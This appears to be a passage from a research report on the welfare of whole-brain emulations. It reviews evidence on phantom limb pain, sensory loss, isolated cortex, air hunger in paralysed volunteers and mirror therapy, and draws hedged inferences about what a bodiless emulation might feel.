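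A better test would be to record each patient's pain in detail before the amputation, then ask independent judges to match the phantom pains to the earlier descriptions without knowing which patient each came from. If they did better than chance, the phantom would contain some trace of the earlier pain. This matters for an emulation because a faithful copy of a brain would include any pain memory stored there, and synthetic signals might reactivate it. This inference depends on a theory that nobody has confirmed.

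### Trials of pain relief around the time of surgery

If earlier pain contributes to phantom pain by either route, relieving it before the amputation should help. Most early trials used an epidural, in which a thin tube in the back delivers drugs near the nerve roots and spinal cord.

*Phantom limb pain in amputees during the first 12 months* (Bach, Noreng and Tjéllden, 1988) studied 25 people. Eleven received an epidural of morphine and the local anaesthetic bupivacaine for 72 hours before the operation, and the other 14 received ordinary painkillers. Six months later, phantom pain was less common in the epidural group. According to the editorial *Do We Have the Tools to Prevent Phantom Limb Pain* (2011), nobody in the epidural group had pain after a year, compared with three of the 14 others. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The researchers also assigned treatments by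 year of birth, so staff could have known in advance which treatment a patient would get.

Nikolajsen, Ilkjaer and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised trial of epidural bupivacaine and morphine*, ran a larger trial in which neither patients nor assessors knew who had received which treatment. Before and during the operation, 29 people received bupivacaine and morphine through an epidural, while 31 received salt water through the epidural and morphine by mouth or injection. The epidural drugs were started a median of 18 hours before surgery. Everyone had general anaesthesia for the amputation and epidural pain relief afterwards.

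The early epidural made no difference. After a week, 51.9% of the people who had received it had phantom pain, compared with 55.6% of the control group. The figures were 82.4% and 50% after three months, and 75% and 68.8% after a year. The 82.4% is 14 people out of 17, so 12 of the original 29 were missing from the results by then. With so few people left, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

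Karanikolas, Aretha and colleagues (2011), in *Optimized perioperative analgesia reduces chronic phantom limb pain intensity, prevalence, and frequency*, divided 65 people into five groups. Four groups received stronger pain relief from 48 hours before the amputation until 48 hours after it, through an epidural, intravenous fentanyl, or one followed by the other. Patients gave themselves the fentanyl, an opioid, by pressing a button. The fifth group received conventional painkillers and, according to the University of Patras's trial registration, *Optimized Perioperative Analgesia Reduces the Prevalence and the Intensity of Phantom Pain* (2007), sham treatments with salt water. Phantom pain at six months was lower with the stronger pain relief, whether epidural or intravenous. One group had fentanyl and general anaesthesia with no nerve block, so the benefit, if real, may come from good pain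 relief in general rather than from the epidural itself. With about 13 people in each group, the trial can't show which treatment works best.

Reviews have not found a reliable way to prevent phantom pain. *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation* (2026) summarises an analysis of ten studies, with 731 people in total, that tested tubes delivering anaesthetic beside the cut nerves. The tubes reduced pain and the need for morphine after surgery, but there was no evidence that they reduced phantom pain later. *The mechanisms and management of persistent postsurgical pain* (2023) describes a Cochrane review which found that regional anaesthesia made lasting pain less likely after chest and breast surgery. The amputation trials in that review couldn't be pooled because their treatments and ways of reporting results differed too much. *Systematic review of the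 effectiveness of local anaesthetics* (2025) gives similar reasons for not pooling its studies, and adds that most were small and few followed patients for long enough.

### Why the trials disagree

The quality of the studies explains much of the disagreement. Nikolajsen's thesis lists 16 studies of prevention, some of blocks and some of other drugs. None of the six that were both randomised and blinded found a long-term benefit, but seven of the other ten did. This pattern suggests that expectation, or differences between the groups at the start, produced some of the reported benefits. The trial by Karanikolas and colleagues, which is too recent to be in the list, is an exception if its sham treatments kept patients from guessing their group.

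The blocks may also have been too short. Many patients had been in pain from poor circulation for months or years, so 18 hours of relief may have come too late to reverse any sensitisation. The cut nerves can keep sending signals after a block ends. In a study by Borghi and colleagues that Nikolajsen describes, 71 people received anaesthetic beside the nerves for a median of 30 days after the amputation, and doctors restarted it if the phantom pain came back. A year later, only 3% had severe or intolerable phantom pain. But the study had no comparison group, and only about 5% to 10% of amputees in general have severe phantom pain.

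The trials also test different things. Katz points out in a commentary that pain before the operation and the burst of signals from cutting the nerves are separate possible causes of lasting pain. General anaesthesia keeps a patient unconscious but doesn't stop those signals from reaching the spinal cord. In the trial by Bach and colleagues, everyone had a spinal or epidural block during surgery, so the groups differed only in their pain relief beforehand. In the 1997 trial, the control group had no block before or during surgery, yet did no worse than the group that had both. This is evidence against a large effect from the cutting itself, unless the epidural that everyone received afterwards reversed it.

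### Does the earlier pain cause the phantom pain?

Most studies find that pain before an amputation predicts phantom pain, but they disagree on how long the link lasts. Nikolajsen's group interviewed 56 people. Those who had rated their pain before the amputation above 20 out of 100 were more likely to have phantom pain after a week and after three months, but by six months the difference was no longer significant. Jensen's group still found a link at six months, but not at two years. A third prospective study followed 57 people and found that more intense pain before the amputation predicted phantom pain two years later.

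The largest estimate comes from a telephone survey of 391 amputees in China. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *The pre-amputation pain and the postoperative deafferentation are the risk factors*, found that the odds of phantom pain were about ten times as high in people who reported pain before the amputation. But people who are in pain now may be more likely to remember earlier pain. Associations like this also may not be causal. The odds were nearly five times as high in people who had received pain relief after surgery, perhaps only because people in more pain were given more of it.

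Other comparisons found no link. Katz and Melzack cite a study of 25 people who had lost a whole leg to cancer. Phantom pain developed in 14 of the 16 who had been in pain before the amputation and in eight of the nine who had not. Nikolajsen describes a study of 40 people who lost an arm in Sierra Leone's civil war. Just over half lost it at the moment of injury. The others had an injured arm for an average of ten days, presumably in severe pain, before surgeons amputated it. The two groups were about equally likely to develop phantom pain.

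Even where the two pains are linked, something else could cause both. Schone and colleagues suggest that genes or psychological traits may make some people more prone to lasting pain. The best way to test whether the earlier pain causes phantom pain is to treat it in some patients and not in others, chosen at random. Trials that did this had conflicting results. Pain before an amputation is a warning sign, but many people develop phantom pain without it, and some who had severe pain never do. It may well add to phantom pain in the first weeks, as the rat experiments suggest, but the evidence that it causes pain lasting for years is weak.

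## What happens when the brain loses most of its input from the body?

Losing most of the input from the body can affect experience in very different ways. It can be frightening, but some people adapt to it over years, and others pay to spend an hour with as little input as possible because it relaxes them. Cortex that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain goes into a state like deep sleep and may have no experience at all. These differences depend partly on which signals stop, not only on how many.

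### Phantoms in healthy limbs

Anaesthetic can give a person with a healthy arm a phantom arm within half an hour. Bromage and Melzack (1974), in *Phantom Limbs and the Body Schema*, observed 110 people, most of them surgical patients, after an injection of anaesthetic around the brachial plexus. Everyone lay with their arms straight by their sides. Once the arm was numb, the researchers asked them to close their eyes and use the other arm to copy the position they felt it was in. Ninety-five (86%) had a phantom. It seemed to float above the body, with the elbow and fingers half bent, and it stayed there when the researchers moved the real arm.

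Bromage also had a block in his own left arm. He felt his hand floating palm down about 30 cm above his hip, but a colleague had moved his real hand above and behind his head. The block had left some feeling in his fingers, which strengthened the illusion because he felt the sensations in the phantom hand rather than where his real hand was.

When people looked at the numb arm, they usually felt the phantom jump into it at once. In 16 patients the phantom stayed where it was, even when they concentrated hard on the real arm. All 16 had a complete block of feeling and movement, so leftover signals from the arm are unlikely to explain their phantoms. But Bromage and Melzack accept that an arm can seem completely numb while some nerve fibres still work.

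Each joint of the phantom arm felt close to the middle of its range. The average phantom elbow was bent to 68 degrees, and the midpoint for a real elbow is 75. This posture was not a memory of the arm's last position, because the arm had been straight. Bromage and Melzack suggested that the brain either averages a lifetime of movements or inherits a posture of readiness. They leaned towards the second idea but admitted that nobody could prove it. People showed the phantom arm's position by copying it with their other arm, which might have favoured comfortable positions, but they described their phantom legs in words, and those were half bent too.

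Phantom legs appeared in five of nine people after a spinal block, but in the amputees whom Vaso and colleagues tested, the same kind of injection usually made the phantom disappear. Bromage and Melzack regard the two kinds of phantom as fundamentally different, partly because an amputee still gets signals from the joints above the cut. Another possible difference is that an amputee's phantom depends on firing in the cut nerves, while a phantom in a healthy limb appears when normal signals stop. If so, an emulation that lost a limb's signals could feel a phantom even without a model of damaged nerves. It's unclear whether that phantom would hurt, because Bromage and Melzack reported where the phantoms were but not whether any were painful.

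*The Homuncular Jigsaw*, a review of research on nerve blocks and avulsions, reports that these phantoms often fade as the anaesthetic wears off. *Phantom Sensations Following Brachial Plexus Nerve Block* (Russell and Tsao, 2018) describes an exception, a 54-year-old woman whose fingers felt heavy, tingling and stuck in a stacked position after an operation on her thumb. The feeling lasted about 69 hours after the block had worn off. Russell and Tsao think the cortex was slow to recover from the loss of input, although the surgery may also have contributed.

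### Living without touch or position sense

Ian Waterman, known in research papers as IW, lost all sense of touch and position below the neck when he was 19, probably because of an autoimmune reaction to a fever. *IW*, by McNeill, Quaeghebeur and Duncan, reports that he woke after three days unable to control his body, although he wasn't paralysed.

A woman known as GL had a similar illness at 31 and lost these senses from about the mouth down. In both people, the illness destroyed the thick nerve fibres that carry touch and position signals but spared the thin ones that carry pain and temperature. *On the Auditory-Proprioception Substitution Hypothesis* reports that only 1.6% of the fibres in a sample of GL's nerve were thick. Electrical stimulation of the nerves in either person's arms produced no measurable response in the cortex.

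IW's motor nerves still worked, but at first he couldn't control his movements. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* reports that he taught himself to move again over several years, by watching his limbs and thinking about each action. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* adds that he imagines where his limbs should be and plans every movement in advance. Even sitting takes attention, and a head cold forces him to go to bed because he can't concentrate enough to move.

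By the mid-1980s IW could walk into a clinic and sit chatting calmly in a chair, a doctor who met him there recalls in OUPblog's *Movement without touch*. GL can reach for and grasp objects when she watches her hand, but she never regained the ability to walk unaided. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* reports that she gave up trying because walking was so demanding. When IW was 65 and GL was 70, both used wheelchairs, according to *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives*.

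According to an article from the American Psychological Association, neither of them fidgets, and they move little when they aren't looking at their bodies. The article also describes early results from a brain scan of IW, in which an area of the frontal cortex that controls visual attention was active when he watched himself make a simple finger movement. Most people make this movement automatically, without activity in that area. His recovery therefore seems to rely on a substitute for the lost sense, and it still takes effort decades later.

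It is not clear whether either of them has had phantom pain. Researchers have mostly studied how they move, and describe their perception of pain as normal, which only means that things that should hurt do hurt. A summary of their condition would probably mention constant pain throughout the body, but could easily omit occasional pain. Their cases also can't show what happens when all bodily signals stop, because both kept their thin fibres, their sense of balance, and feeling in at least part of the face.

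An emulation with a camera and a simulated body, but no sense of touch or position, might be in a situation similar to IW's. If it learned as he did, it could control the body by sight, but only slowly and with constant attention.

### Sensory deprivation and flotation

In a flotation tank, the nerves are healthy but have little to respond to. The person lies in the dark and quiet on warm water that contains enough Epsom salt to keep them afloat. This minimises sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touch, along with feelings of temperature, gravity and position (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018, *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*). Signals from inside the body, such as the heartbeat and breathing, remain.

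The most consistent finding in healthy people is that they feel less stressed and more relaxed after floating, according to *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy*. Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, tested floating as a treatment for generalised anxiety, randomly assigning 25 people to twelve sessions and 25 to a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly in the people who floated, and the improvement lasted at least six months. But everyone knew which group they were in, and a waiting list doesn't control for the effect of expecting to feel better.

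Feinstein and colleagues gave a single one-hour float to 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders, most of whom also had depression, but had no control group of people who didn't float. A later trial, *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, reports that in earlier research on such patients, anxiety and depression eased for more than 48 hours after one float. That trial offered 75 people six sessions, either in a pool or in a reclining chair. The pool group that could choose how long and how often to float attended 89% of sessions, compared with 85% for the pool group with a fixed schedule, a difference too small to show that choice mattered.

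Sensory deprivation can also cause hallucinations. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) compares the hallucinations of people in deprivation tanks with those of astronauts in weightlessness and patients with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome. The syndrome inflames the nerves, which can cause complete paralysis and block most sensory signals. Many patients have vivid dreams and intense hallucinations, and some who recovered remembered being conscious while paralysed.

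A person in a flotation tank chose to be there, knows when the session will end and can get out at any time. None of this is true of a paralysed patient, which plausibly helps explain why the floater is calm and the patient may not be. But the patient is also seriously ill, sleeps badly and has lost far more input, so we can't tell from this comparison how much consent and control matter. We can't tell from the flotation trials either, because all the participants volunteered. Those in the 2024 trial may also have been unusually willing to float, since 1,715 people were screened to find 75 participants.

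### Experience without the outside world

People can have experiences while receiving almost no input from outside, as they do in dreams. Bayne and colleagues also describe ketamine, an anaesthetic that at some doses blocks signals from both the outside world and the body, and can cause vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences.

Other anaesthetics can also leave people conscious. For *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 healthy men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them and immediately asked what they had experienced. In a second experiment, they woke 37 sleeping men and asked them the same question. Most of the men who had been unresponsive reported some experience. But drugs and sleep change the brain itself as well as its input, so these results don't show what losing input would do on its own.

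### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Some children with severe epilepsy have an operation called a hemispherotomy. Surgeons cut the connections between the diseased half of the cortex and the rest of the brain, but leave that half in the skull with its blood supply. It can no longer receive signals from the body or control movement, although in some cases it still receives smell signals. The other half keeps its connections, and the child remains awake and able to talk about what they feel.

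To find out what the isolated half does, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analysed recordings from scalp electrodes in ten awake children, before surgery and between 7 and 35 months after it. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere, and three those of a large area at the back of one. The researchers measured slow waves of less than two cycles per second. They also measured how steeply the power of the signal falls as its frequency rises, by fitting a straight line:

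log P(f) = a + b × log f

Here P(f) is the power at frequency f, a is a constant, and b, the slope, is the spectral exponent. A more negative b means slow activity makes up more of the signal, as it does in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

After surgery, the isolated cortex had more slow waves and a more negative exponent in all ten children. In a comparison with 44 healthy children recorded awake and asleep, the isolated cortex's exponent fell, on average, between those of the two deeper stages of dreamless sleep, while the exponent of the connected half of the brain was similar to that of awake children. Activity in the diseased cortex was already somewhat slow before the operation, but the surgery slowed it much further.

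The connected half had also lost its links to the other hemisphere, yet it didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the isolated cortex slowed mainly because it had lost signals from deeper structures, such as the thalamus and brainstem, which normally keep the cortex awake. Slow waves also appear in animals when researchers isolate a large enough piece of cortex.

The slow waves were smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and the isolated cortex had no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce. Healthy sleepers who show slow waves with few spindles and little fast activity tend to report having had no experience. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

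They are cautious about this conclusion because slow waves don't always mean unconsciousness. In the studies of dreamless sleep that they cite, people woken at night reported a dream between 12% and 45% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small brain areas that behave as if awake.

The evidence from brain scans is less clear. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) found organised networks of activity in isolated hemispheres, and a computer program matched the pattern to that of minimally conscious patients. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after the operation, eight of whom had an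 isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In these eight, activity in parts of the default-mode network, which is active during daydreaming and remembering, still rose and fell together, but the usual opposition between this network and other areas was weaker than in healthy people.

Bauer and colleagues treat activity in this network as necessary for consciousness but not enough to prove it. Colombo and colleagues question how much the presence or absence of this activity reveals about consciousness. The activity can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, and psychedelic drugs can disrupt it during vivid experiences. The electrical recordings are better evidence about the isolated cortex, but they can't establish whether it is conscious.

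### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini call a conscious system with no sensory input and no way to express itself an "island of awareness". In 2020, before all three worked on the study of the ten children, they proposed isolated hemispheres as one possible case, along with brain tissue grown from stem cells and whole brains kept alive outside the body. The last is the closest to an emulation without a body. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell functions. The researchers found no brain-wide electrical activity, but the fluid used to sustain the brains contained a substance that suppresses it.

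An island of awareness could not report that it was conscious, so Bayne and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of its activity. In one method, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is more complex in people who are awake or dreaming than in people who are unconscious. The method has detected consciousness in patients who couldn't respond.

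Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020) object in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* that a network might be complex without being conscious. They also doubt that a complexity threshold set in healthy people applies to a very different system. A resting body temperature of 40 °C, for example, is a sign of illness in a woman but normal in a bird. To set the right threshold for an isolated brain, researchers would need an independent sign of when it was conscious, which by definition it can't give.

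In a reply published with the letter from Cecconi and colleagues, Bayne, Seth and Massimini say that complexity can be a sign of consciousness without being consciousness itself, just as crying is a sign of pain. They add that anyone who thinks animals are conscious also has to apply signs first tested in humans. They also argue that because isolated brains contain neurons, there is no need to ask whether consciousness depends on biological material. That argument wouldn't apply to an emulation, which would run on a computer.

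Whether isolated cortex can be conscious also depends on what the signals from deeper structures contribute. They might only enable the cortex to support consciousness, in which case artificial stimulation could replace them. Alternatively, activity in the thalamus and brainstem might be part of what makes a brain conscious. In that case, a whole brain could be an island of awareness even though a disconnected hemisphere could not. Some philosophers hold that consciousness also extends into the body and its surroundings, which would rule out both.

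The slow waves are therefore a poor guide to what a whole-brain emulation would be like without a body. Such an emulation would include the thalamus and brainstem, so its cortex would still receive the signals that hemispherotomy cuts off. Guillain-Barré syndrome is a closer comparison, because it leaves the brain's internal connections intact while most signals from the body are lost. The few electrical recordings from severe cases show brain activity that resembles wakefulness or is only mildly slowed, at least early in the illness. This suggests that a whole-brain emulation might stay awake without a body, although the patients' nerves were not completely blocked. An emulation of the cortex alone would be more likely to show sleep-like slow waves unless its builders replaced the missing signals.

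## Can a brain without lungs feel short of air?

A brain can feel short of air without using the breathing muscles, and it may not need lungs either. Fully paralysed volunteers felt severe air hunger, the distressing feeling of not getting enough air, after researchers slightly raised the carbon dioxide in their blood. Signals from the lungs mainly relieve the feeling. An emulation without a body would lose that relief, but if it included the brainstem, it would keep many of the sensors and circuits that produce air hunger.

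### How air hunger arises

The body constantly makes carbon dioxide, and the lungs remove it. If it builds up, it activates sensors in the brainstem and in the carotid bodies, small organs in the neck that also respond to low oxygen. Both increase activity in the brainstem circuits that send commands to the breathing muscles. According to the review *Air Hunger* (2021), the leading explanation is that these circuits also send a copy of the commands to higher parts of the brain, and the person feels this copy as an urge to breathe.

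When the lungs inflate, their stretch receptors send signals to the brainstem along the vagus nerve, and the urge to breathe weakens. Researchers don't know whether the urge is reduced in the brainstem or in the cortex, but the effect is strong. In one experiment, a person held their breath as long as possible and then took five breaths of a gas containing 7.5% carbon dioxide and only 8.2% oxygen. The person's blood gases got worse, but the discomfort eased enough for a second breath hold.

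Several findings support the idea that air hunger comes from a copy of the brain's command to breathe. When researchers paused the ventilator of a paralysed cat without a cortex, carbon dioxide rose, the breathing command grew stronger, and cells in the thalamus became much more active. *Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger* (Moosavi, Golestanian and colleagues, 2003) reports that, in people, low oxygen and high carbon dioxide cause equal air hunger when they drive breathing equally. This is what we would expect if the feeling depended on the drive to breathe and not on either gas in particular.

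The source of the breathing command also matters. In *Acute partial paralysis alters perceptions of air, hunger, work and effort*, Moosavi, Topulos and colleagues (2000) had people breathe about 30 litres a minute, either because their carbon dioxide was high or because they chose to. A drug then weakened their muscles, so the same amount of breathing took stronger commands. Breathing felt like harder work in both conditions, but air hunger increased only when carbon dioxide was high, and people breathing hard by choice felt none. The copy of the command that produces air hunger therefore seems to come from the automatic command in the brainstem, not the deliberate one in the cortex.

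### Air hunger in paralysed people

In 1989, a group led by the physiologist Robert Banzett reported that quadriplegic people on ventilators, who couldn't use their breathing muscles normally, still felt air hunger when their carbon dioxide rose. This was evidence against the earlier view that air hunger required the breathing muscles to contract. Researchers had held that view partly because volunteers paralysed with curare had tolerated long breath holds.

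*Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) reports a later, stricter test. The researchers gave four healthy, unsedated volunteers a drug that paralysed them completely. A ventilator supplied oxygen-rich gas in breaths of a fixed size and rate, while the researchers secretly changed the amount of carbon dioxide. They measured the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath in Torr, a unit of pressure, and a typical resting value is about 40 Torr.

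The volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. At a median of 35 Torr they felt little or no air hunger, and at 44 Torr all four felt it severely. Before the paralysis, they had given the same ratings at almost the same levels. They said afterwards that the feeling was like holding their breath, and that paralysis made no fundamental difference to it.

The study had only four volunteers, and at least one was also an author. But the volunteers didn't know when the gas changed, the effect was large in all of them, and a separate laboratory got the same result. This is strong evidence that air hunger can occur without muscle contraction or any signals it produces.

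The body may still add to breathlessness. *Respiratory Dysfunction and Management in Spinal Cord Injury* (2006) notes that steadily high carbon dioxide causes less breathlessness in people with tetraplegia (quadriplegia) than in people without a spinal cord injury.

### How the lungs relieve it

The paralysed volunteers had no working breathing muscles, but the ventilator still stretched their lungs. To test what the stretching does, researchers studied five people with high spinal cord injuries who had no feeling in the chest wall. The vagus nerve, which carries stretch signals from the lungs, was still intact because it runs outside the spinal cord. The researchers held carbon dioxide at a constant raised level, kept the ventilator's rate the same and varied the size of the breaths. In four of the five people, smaller breaths caused clearly more air hunger, which felt almost identical to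 the air hunger that carbon dioxide had caused earlier.

Signals from the lungs and upper airways are therefore enough to provide relief. Signals from the chest wall may help too. Surgeons cut the lungs' nerves during a heart-lung transplant, but larger breaths still give transplant patients some relief. The relief is smaller than in quadriplegic people. *Respiratory Dysfunction and Management in Spinal Cord Injury* attributes it to the chest wall. Later work cited in *Air Hunger* weakens that conclusion, because it found that some of the lungs' nerve supply returns after a transplant.

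Breaths can relieve air hunger even when the person doesn't control them. In *Self-control and external control of mechanical ventilation give equal air hunger relief* (1998), larger breaths from a ventilator gave the same relief whether the person or the experimenter set their size.

The closest comparison to a brain with no lung signals comes from experiments on paralysed cats whose brainstems had been disconnected from the higher brain. A cell in the midbrain was silent while the ventilator ran and became active when the ventilator paused. After researchers cut both vagus nerves, which carry signals from the lungs, the cell was active all the time, even while the ventilator filled the lungs. If this cell carries a copy of the breathing command, losing the lung signals leaves that copy permanently uninhibited. But the cats' cortex was disconnected, so the experiment can't show that this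 activity would cause a feeling.

### People with unusual responses to carbon dioxide

People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare condition usually present from birth, have lungs but lack normal air hunger. Their brainstem doesn't properly increase breathing when carbon dioxide rises. Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993) studied five patients aged 8 to 17 in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*. The lack of normal air hunger in this condition fits the idea that the feeling depends on the brainstem's drive to breathe, and that high carbon dioxide alone doesn't cause the cortex to produce it.

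An emulation without working carbon dioxide sensors might also feel no air hunger. But these patients have lacked the normal response since birth, and an adult who lost it suddenly might react differently, just as an adult who loses an arm differs from someone born without one.

The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is important for fear, is active during air hunger in healthy people. In 2013, a team led by Justin Feinstein gave three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides a breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. The amygdala is therefore not necessary for this kind of panic, and leaving it out of an emulation would not guarantee that the emulation couldn't experience it.

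The insula, a fold of cortex involved in feeling the body's internal state, may matter more. It was active in all 16 brain-imaging studies of uncomfortable breathing that *Air Hunger* compares. *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma* describes three people with slow-growing tumours in the insula whose sense of breathlessness was weaker than normal, though so few cases are suggestive at best.

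### A worked example for an emulated brainstem

Everything in this example is an inference from the experiments above. A simple equation can show how the two influences might combine:

H = a(P − P₀) − bS

H is the strength of air hunger, with negative values treated as zero. P is the simulated carbon dioxide level, and P₀ is the level above which a brain with no lung signals would begin to feel air hunger. S is the strength of stretch signals. The constants a and b set how much each influence matters. The real relationship is more complicated and differs between people.

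Suppose the builders hold carbon dioxide at 40 Torr and supply no lung signals, so S is zero. The emulation then feels air hunger if P₀ is below 40. Nobody knows whether P₀ is that low. The paralysed volunteers felt little or no air hunger at 35 Torr, but their lungs were still being stretched, more than 12 times a minute in the one case for which *Air Hunger* gives the rate. Less breathing lowers the carbon dioxide level at which air hunger begins, so with no stretching at all it might begin at or below a normal level.

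This is hard to test in people, because someone who breathes too little soon accumulates carbon dioxide. *Air Hunger* notes that keeping the level normal would take extraordinary methods, such as a machine that removes the gas from the blood outside the body. Patients already on such machines might provide an answer. For now, the cats with cut vagus nerves are a reason to worry about this setting, even though its carbon dioxide value is normal.

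The second option is to keep carbon dioxide at 40 Torr and add simulated stretch signals. This would probably cause little or no air hunger, since it resembles the state of a healthy person at rest or a paralysed person on a well-adjusted ventilator. The signals wouldn't have to follow the emulation's own breathing commands, since people get the same relief from breaths that someone else controls. A steady rhythm might be enough while the emulation is at rest. But the simulated breaths would have to be large enough, because smaller breaths brought air hunger back in the quadriplegic patients.

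The most dangerous setting is probably one in which carbon dioxide drifts upward, which could happen if a body model produced the gas but had no lungs to remove it. When a person stops breathing, carbon dioxide typically rises by several Torr in the first minute and more slowly after that. It would take only a few minutes to rise by the 9 Torr that separated comfort from severe air hunger in the paralysed volunteers. The emulated brainstem would send stronger and stronger breathing commands, with no effect. In another experiment, volunteers reached the limit of what they could tolerate with carbon dioxide only 6 Torr above its resting level, once researchers had cut their breathing far enough.

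A slow rise in carbon dioxide might be easier to bear. Over one to three days, researchers raised carbon dioxide from 27 to 41 Torr in four people who depended on ventilators, without changing their breaths. Their air hunger response adapted to the new level. A standard value of 40 Torr could therefore be wrong for some people. Someone used to 27 Torr might feel air hunger at once if their emulation started at 40. The adaptation may also depend on slow changes in blood chemistry, which a crude body model might leave out.

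If the builders never define a carbon dioxide value, the result depends on how the software handles the missing value. Treating it as zero would probably remove both the drive to breathe and the air hunger. But every living brain contains some carbon dioxide, so the model might behave abnormally in other ways. An invalid value could also spread through the calculations and stop the emulation from working. Or the sensors might stay at the activity they had when the original brain was preserved. If that person had died short of air, the emulation could start with the sensors strongly active and no way to quiet them.

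The carotid bodies lie outside the brain, so their signals would also be missing, but this is less of a concern than missing signals from the lungs, which would resemble not breathing. According to *Physiology of nitrogen*, breathing extra oxygen almost silences the carotid bodies and reduces or abolishes breathlessness, and people whose carotid bodies have been removed can hold their breath for much longer. Losing these signals would therefore resemble having plenty of oxygen.

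### Is a model of blood oxygen enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a relatively simple model of blood oxygenation "might be enough" for a simulated body, but they were discussing how to give the brain the right feedback during exertion, not how to prevent air hunger. Oxygen alone does not prevent air hunger. Banzett's paralysed volunteers breathed oxygen-rich gas throughout and still felt severe air hunger at 44 Torr of carbon dioxide. An emulation could therefore feel that it was suffocating even if its body model signalled perfect oxygen levels.

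The fix looks fairly simple. A model that tracks how the lungs take up oxygen could also track how they remove carbon dioxide. Sandberg and Bostrom already include lung stretch receptors among the sensors that a simulated body would convert into nerve impulses, so their wider plan covers relief from breathlessness as well as oxygen. A simple model may still work if it includes both gases and the stretch signals, and if stronger breathing commands lower the carbon dioxide.

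Builders could miss air hunger in an emulation if they checked only whether it worked. The paralysed volunteers could still rate their discomfort every 45 seconds when it was severe, so an emulation might also perform simple tasks while in severe discomfort. A better check would repeat the 1990 experiment by changing the simulated carbon dioxide level without warning and asking the emulation to rate any air hunger.

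### Heartbeat, hunger, thirst and temperature

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. Builders would need to know which sensors are inside the brain, and whether losing a signal from outside it would cause a feeling or remove one. The answers are again inferences and differ between signals.

For hunger, a missing signal could be harmful. Fat cells release leptin, a hormone that reduces hunger, and people born unable to make it are intensely hungry from infancy. An emulated brain that received no leptin might respond as if the body were starving. The stomach releases ghrelin, which increases hunger, so leaving it out would tend to make the emulation less hungry. Sandberg and Bostrom propose simple nutrient and hormone models if builders want a realistic response to hunger and eating. But even an emulation that never eats might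 need a leptin value to avoid constant hunger.

Thirst is more like the response to carbon dioxide. Cells in and near the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, respond when the blood becomes too salty. If the emulation included these cells, a wrong salt value could make it thirsty, and without a mouth or throat, it would lack the early relief that drinking brings. Keeping the salt value normal would probably prevent this.

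The hypothalamus also contains cells that respond to the brain's own temperature. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest giving each simulated object a temperature that the skin can sense, but that would not set the brain's temperature. A builder would have to specify both, or the emulation might feel hot or cold for no apparent reason.

For the heartbeat, the main risk is losing signals from the pressure sensors in the large arteries, which fire less when blood pressure falls. Without those signals, the brainstem would probably respond as it does to a severe drop in pressure, by sending stronger commands to the heart and blood vessels. It's unclear whether the emulation would feel anything. People with very low blood pressure feel faint largely because too little blood reaches the brain, and an emulation doesn't need blood.

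## Do mirror therapy, imagery training and virtual reality relieve phantom pain?

Many people with phantom limb pain report less pain after training with a mirror, imagined movements or a virtual limb. It is much less certain that the mirror, imagery or virtual limb itself causes the relief. When researchers compare one of these treatments with a believable sham treatment, the difference is often small or absent. Few trials have followed patients for more than six months.

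### The mirror box

In mirror therapy, the patient sits with an upright mirror between the arms or legs and the stump hidden behind the mirror. The reflection of the healthy limb appears where the missing one should be. The patient moves the healthy hand or foot, watches the reflection and tries to make the phantom do the same. Patients typically do one session of about 15 minutes a day, and can do it at home.

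Vilayanur Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran introduced mirror therapy in 1996 with ten arm amputees. Six felt the phantom move when the reflection moved, including one man whose phantom had not moved for ten years. Five had painful clenching spasms in the phantom hand, and four of them got relief when they saw the hand open in the mirror. The study had no comparison group. Wu and colleagues say this work showed that visual feedback reduces pain by altering the brain's map in real time. The experiment can't support the claim about the map, because it recorded only what the patients felt.

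In 2007, a team led by Brenda Chan at a US military hospital compared three treatments in 22 people who had lost a leg or foot. One group moved the phantom while watching a mirror, another made the same movements with the mirror covered by a sheet, and a third closed their eyes and imagined the movements. They practised for 15 minutes a day for four weeks, and 18 people finished, six in each group. Pain fell in all six people who used the mirror, one of the six with the covered mirror and two of the six who used imagery. Nine people from the other two groups then switched to the mirror, and eight of them improved. *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Mirror Therapy* (Finn, Perry and colleagues, 2017), by a team that included some of the same researchers, tested 15 men who had lost an arm. Pain again became milder and shorter with the mirror.

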